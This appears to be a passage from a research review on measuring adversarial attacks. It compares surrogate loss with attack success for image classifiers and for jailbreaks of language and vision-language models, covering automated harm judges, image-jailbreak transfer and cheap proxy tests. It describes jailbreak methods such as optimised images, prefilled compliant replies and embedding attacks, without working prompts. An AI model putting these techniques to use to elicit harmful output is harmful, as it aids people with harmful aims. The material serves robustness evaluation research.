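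Measurement was harder here than in the laboratory because the services returned several labels at once, and these did not match ImageNet's. Mao and colleagues matched the labels by hand and ignored predictions below a confidence threshold. Errors in this process would make any real relationship between confidence and transfer look weaker. They may also help explain why Mao and colleagues found no clear benefit or harm from adversarial training and data augmentation, whereas Zhang, Hu and colleagues found large effects from both.

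### When surrogate-model loss is informative

Surrogate loss is most informative when the surrogate stays the same. The table gives invented results for a short and a long attack on two surrogates, with both attacks tested on the same defended target.

| Surrogate | Attack | Mean loss on surrogate | Success on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Short | 8.0 | 3% |
| Undefended | Long | 12.0 | 5% |
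| Defended | Short | 1.2 | 9% |
| Defended | Long | 1.6 | 13% |

On each surrogate, the attack with the higher loss fools the target more often. But across all four rows, the two attacks with the highest losses have the lowest success rates. A researcher who combined results from several surrogates could therefore conclude that raising the loss makes transfer worse.

The attacks should also be compared on the same images, with the same loss function and perturbation budget. Researchers should compare the ℓ2 norms of the perturbations as well, because two attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget can use very different amounts of it. If the attack with the higher loss also changes the image more, its better transfer may come from the larger change.

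The surrogate's loss is useful only while the attack is still improving in a way that affects the target. In a targeted attack, cross-entropy can level off while transfer is still improving, and the raw logits are then more informative. In a long untargeted attack, the surrogate's loss or rank can keep rising after success on the target has levelled off.

Researchers can check for this by testing the examples on a few models they did not use to build them. Miller and Vosoughi's results suggest that the findings of such a check can apply to other targets, since the same early version of a surrogate usually worked best on several architectures. But those architectures were all ordinary convolutional networks. The test models should also include defended models if the target might be defended, and other kinds of classifier if it might not be a neural network.

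## Loss and attack success in language and vision-language models

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so it is clear whether an attack has changed its answer. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can express the same content in many ways. Researchers therefore compute the loss on one reply chosen in advance, but judge success from what the model writes. Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

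### The loss on a chosen reply

For an input *x* and a chosen reply with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the average loss is

$$\bar{\ell} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The attacker wants this reply, so a lower loss means a stronger attack, as in a targeted attack on a classifier.

During this calculation, the model predicts each token of the chosen reply from the tokens before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. In ordinary generation, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, each prediction depends on the tokens that the model has already written. Most of the average loss therefore reflects how the model would continue a reply that it might never start.

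Suppose a 20-token reply has a loss of 3.0 on its first token and 0.01 on each of the others. The average loss is 0.16, but a model that samples from its probabilities produces the first token 5% of the time, since *e*⁻³ is 0.05. If every token had a loss of 0.16, the model would produce the first token 85% of the time. The probability of the whole reply is about 4% in both cases.

The average also depends on the length of the reply. With a loss of 3.0 on the first token and 0.01 on each later token, a 5-token reply averages 0.61 and a 100-token reply averages 0.04. The model has about a 5% chance of producing the first token in both cases. Average losses on two sets of replies are therefore hard to compare if the lengths differ.

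The opposite error happens when the model gives the unwanted content in different words from the chosen reply. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to phrase the content, each with a probability of 0.0009, so the model gives it 90% of the time. If the chosen reply is one of these phrasings and has 20 tokens, its average loss is 0.35. That is more than twice the loss in the first example, where the model rarely started the chosen reply.

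A classifier must give the target label if the loss on that label is below ln 2. Text has a similar guarantee with a much stricter condition. If the total loss over the tokens of the target reply is below ln 2, each token has a probability above one half, so a model that always picks the most probable token will write that reply exactly. For 20 tokens, this requires an average loss below 0.035. A high loss never guarantees that the attack fails, because the model could say the same thing in other words.

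An attack may also fail even when the model writes the chosen reply. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports that each reply in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, begins with "Sure" and then restates the request. A model could write that sentence and then say nothing useful.

### Judging what the model writes

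Researchers usually have an automated judge decide whether an attack succeeded. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave no definition.

They then applied eight judges to the same 1,040 replies, which came from one attack on two Llama models. By human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), and another made Llama 3 look more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The second classifier counted many refusals as successful attacks, mostly refusals of requests about bombs or weapons. Changing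 the cutoff on one judge's 1–5 ratings lowered the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

These disagreements mattered because the attack rarely worked and the two models were so similar. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. They also agreed that a second, much stronger attack was more successful, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The human labels came from one annotator, so they are a useful reference but not definitive.

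Other comparisons suggest that the choice of judge often affects the success rate more than the ranking of models. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of harmful requests in Bengali, the overall success rate was 53.6% with one language-model judge and 50.0% with another. The two judges' rankings of the tested models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Despite this agreement, the judges could still share the same mistakes.

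When a model can use tools, researchers can sometimes check what the model did instead of judging its words. In *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, the same six attacks had an average success rate of 76.7% when scored by fixed checks of the recorded actions and 83.3% when scored by a language-model judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compared a judge with fixed checks and found that the judge rarely missed a successful attack but counted a moderate number of failed attacks as successes.

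*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for automated judges. It collected human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks on four models, then tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. For some kinds of request, they agreed with one another almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

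This test was unusually hard. The team labelled only replies that a fifth judge had already called harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that judges usually get right. The result is still strong evidence of false alarms. The paper counts 1,437 of the labelled replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so people agreed with the fifth judge only about 22% of the time. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its statement that higher harm ratings were rarer supports the counts.)

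### Image jailbreaks on more than 40 models

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked and evaluated more than 40 of these models, including 18 that they built themselves. Each model joins an image encoder to a language model through a small connecting network. They optimised each image to work with many different harmful requests by lowering the loss on a set of chosen replies. They describe no perturbation budget, so these images are not adversarial examples in the strict sense used for classifiers.

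The researchers measured cross-entropy on requests and replies that they had not used to optimise the image. They also had Claude 3 Opus, a language model, rate each generated reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with a harmful aim), then rescaled the ratings to 0–100%. These percentages are average ratings, not success rates, so a score of 50% could mean that every reply got a 3, or that half got a 5 and half got a 1. The researchers also tried two classifiers as judges but dropped them because they often disagreed with the researchers' own judgements.

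| Image optimised on | Tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model (30 tested) | Other models | Little or no transfer |
| Eight models (three groups) | Models outside the group | No transfer |
| One model | Models with the same starting weights but extra training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| One model | Model with the same starting weights but an extra training stage | No transfer |
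| One model after one pass through its training data | The same model after three passes | About 40%, against about 30% without the attack |
| Eight models very similar to the target | The target | Near the maximum, except for the model with the extra stage |

Every image worked on the models used to optimise it. Optimising on eight models took about as many steps as on one and reached the same loss. But a low loss on all eight did not mean the image would work on a ninth, although attacking several surrogates usually helps against image classifiers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image has so many adjustable pixels that the attack can find a solution specific to the models it was optimised on.

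The two measures differed most clearly in the third row. Cross-entropy on the three target models fell only slightly, which on its own would suggest that the attack barely transferred. The judge's score would suggest substantial transfer, since it rose from about 15% to 40–60%, between a third and three-fifths of the way to the attacked model's score of about 87.5%.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that cross-entropy measures only how likely the chosen reply is, even if the model writes something equally harmful in other words. Averaging over tokens may also have contributed. Suppose a chosen reply has 200 tokens and the attack lowers the loss on the first token from 4.0 to 0.5. The probability of starting the reply rises from 2% to 61%, but the average loss falls by less than 0.02. The replies in this experiment were full answers to the requests, so lower loss on a few decisive tokens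 could easily have had little effect on the average.

The judge's score is also noisy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that random sampling could change success rates by about ten points even without an adversarial image. The ten-point difference after three passes is therefore weak evidence of transfer, but the larger increases in the third row are more convincing.

A success rate also needs a baseline measured without the attack. An earlier paper by Niu and colleagues reported that image jailbreaks transferred between models, but it counted any reply that did not begin with a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply was nonsense. Schaeffer and colleagues took one of its examples of successful transfer, gave the target model the same request without an image, and got almost the same reply.

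They do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks might have done better.

### Inputs and internal representations

Text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, so the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer needs an explanation. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representations usually cannot. They argue that an image attack on a vision-language model behaves more like an attack on representations, because the connecting network turns the image into features that differ from model to model.

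They start with a mathematical example. A model turns an input *x* into a list of *H* numbers, φ(*x*), and computes a score *w* · φ(*x*). A second model uses a rotated version of the same list, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and adjusts its weights to compensate, so its score is always the same:

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

Any change to *x* has the same effect on both models. But if the attacker adds a perturbation δ directly to the internal list, the first score changes by *w* · δ and the second by *w* · *Q*δ. The best δ of a given length points in the same direction as *w*, so the second change divided by the first is

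$$R = \frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between *w* and *Qw*. For a random rotation, this is the cosine between two random directions, typically about ±1/√*H*. With 4,096 numbers in the list, the attack would usually have less than 2% of its original effect on the second model.

The example assumes that both models compute the same function, which guarantees that input attacks transfer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments.

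They first trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations of the input images worked nearly as well on other classifiers as on the ones used to build them. Perturbations of the classifiers' hidden layers transferred much less well, although those at the first layer sometimes did.

For language models, they measured the loss per token on the AdvBench replies and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the replies the model wrote from 1 to 5. They averaged five ratings of each reply and subtracted the score the model got without the attack. To attack internal representations, they optimised a series of vectors fed directly into the model in place of words. These attacks rarely transferred between eight separately developed models. But their success varied greatly between random seeds even on the attacked model, which weakens the comparison.

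The same kind of attack transferred consistently between 13 closely related models, a Llama 3 model and further-trained versions of it. The average cosine between the models' internal representations was above 0.9 for these pairs and below 0.05 for pairs of separately developed models. Another similarity measure, CKA, was above 0.99 for the related models but also reached 0.99 for some unrelated pairs. This fits the theory, because rotating a representation does not change CKA but can stop an attack from transferring.

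Text attacks that used no image did transfer between vision-language models. Gupta and colleagues optimised each attack on two models and tested it on 14 others, where its success rate ranged from 0 to 100%. Transfer seemed better between models with the same underlying language model, while sharing an image encoder made little difference. A low loss did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, because some successful attacks had a slightly lower loss and others had a much higher one.

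The experiments do not fully rule out the earlier explanation that image attacks have too much freedom to fit the attacked model. Attacks on internal representations also adjust very many values, while a text attack chooses a short string of tokens. The best evidence against this explanation is another test, in which Gupta and colleagues perturbed the image features after the connecting network. These perturbations transferred even though the attack could still adjust many values, which suggests that the connecting network is the main obstacle to transfer.

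Their conclusions apply to images meant to work with any harmful request and to models with a separate connecting network. They cite other work in which adversarial images transferred when the attacker had a narrower aim, such as producing one particular output or generally toxic text.

### Predicting an expensive test from a cheap one

Even if loss predicts attack success poorly, researchers may not need a full set of attacks to compare models. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks that require little computation could predict the results of those that require much more. They ran six existing attack methods on 33 models with 300 harmful requests. Together, the methods produced 727 attempts per request, and the combined attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

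The study compared this success rate with those of three tests that need less computation. The first sends the request unchanged, the second supplies the beginning of a compliant reply, and the third adjusts the numerical vectors that represent the input. Each predictor is the share of requests on which the test succeeds, not a loss, even though the third test uses optimisation. The study therefore does not show whether average loss predicts attack success.

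Beyer and colleagues compared two quicker tests with the full set of attacks and report a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94. The rank correlation comes from sending the requests unchanged to models from different families. This test ranked the models well but predicted the success rates of the full attacks poorly, because it usually succeeded less than 5% of the time unless a model was extremely vulnerable. The linear correlation therefore probably comes from the test that adjusts vectors. The full set of attacks took about 29 minutes of computing time per request, compared with about one second for the unchanged request and five for the adjusted vectors.

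Testing with unchanged requests takes the least compute, but it needs enough requests to detect rare successes. If a model complies with 2% of unchanged requests, a test with 50 requests has a 36% chance of finding no successes. With 300 requests, the chance is about 0.2%. Beyer and colleagues found that unchanged requests ranked models best when the test included at least 50 requests, while the vector test did better with fewer. A loss might also distinguish between models whose success rates are close to zero, but they did not test a loss.

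Errors by the judges could affect these correlations. With 727 attempts per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would report at least one false success on about 52% of requests, if its errors were independent. Beyer and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring two classifiers to agree. But the same classifiers scored both the low-compute and high-compute tests, so shared errors could make the low-compute tests look like better predictors than they are.

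### Studies that record loss and success together

*TROPT* (2026) compares 14 methods of searching for adversarial text. It ranks them by the lowest loss each one reaches and uses an automated judge to score the replies. The ranking on language models had a 0.94 correlation with the ranking on embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search. This suggests that a method that does well on one kind of model tends to do well on the other. The correlation does not show how closely a lower loss corresponds to more harmful replies.

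*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) reports both the attack success rate and the change in cross-entropy. The two measures agreed for some models trained with its method, which had a lower success rate and a smaller change in loss. But the change in loss is averaged only over successful attacks, so each model's average comes from a different set of attacks. If a defence stopped the weak attacks but not the strongest, this average could rise even as the model became safer.

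Other studies have tracked written replies during an attack. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often a model refuses separately from how harmful its other replies are, and shows that optimisation can reduce refusals without making those replies more harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harm also stayed mostly flat as attacks progressed. But people rated only replies that a judge had already flagged, so the ratings could have stayed flat even if the number of harmful replies was rising.

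Comparing loss with success is harder on commercial models because their providers may reveal only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Computing the loss requires the probability of every token in the chosen reply, including unlikely ones. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) simulated this restriction for a different measure based on token probabilities. Even with the 200 most likely tokens available at each step, the correlation for one attack was only 0.04. A judge needs only the written reply, so researchers can estimate success on these models even when they cannot compute the loss.
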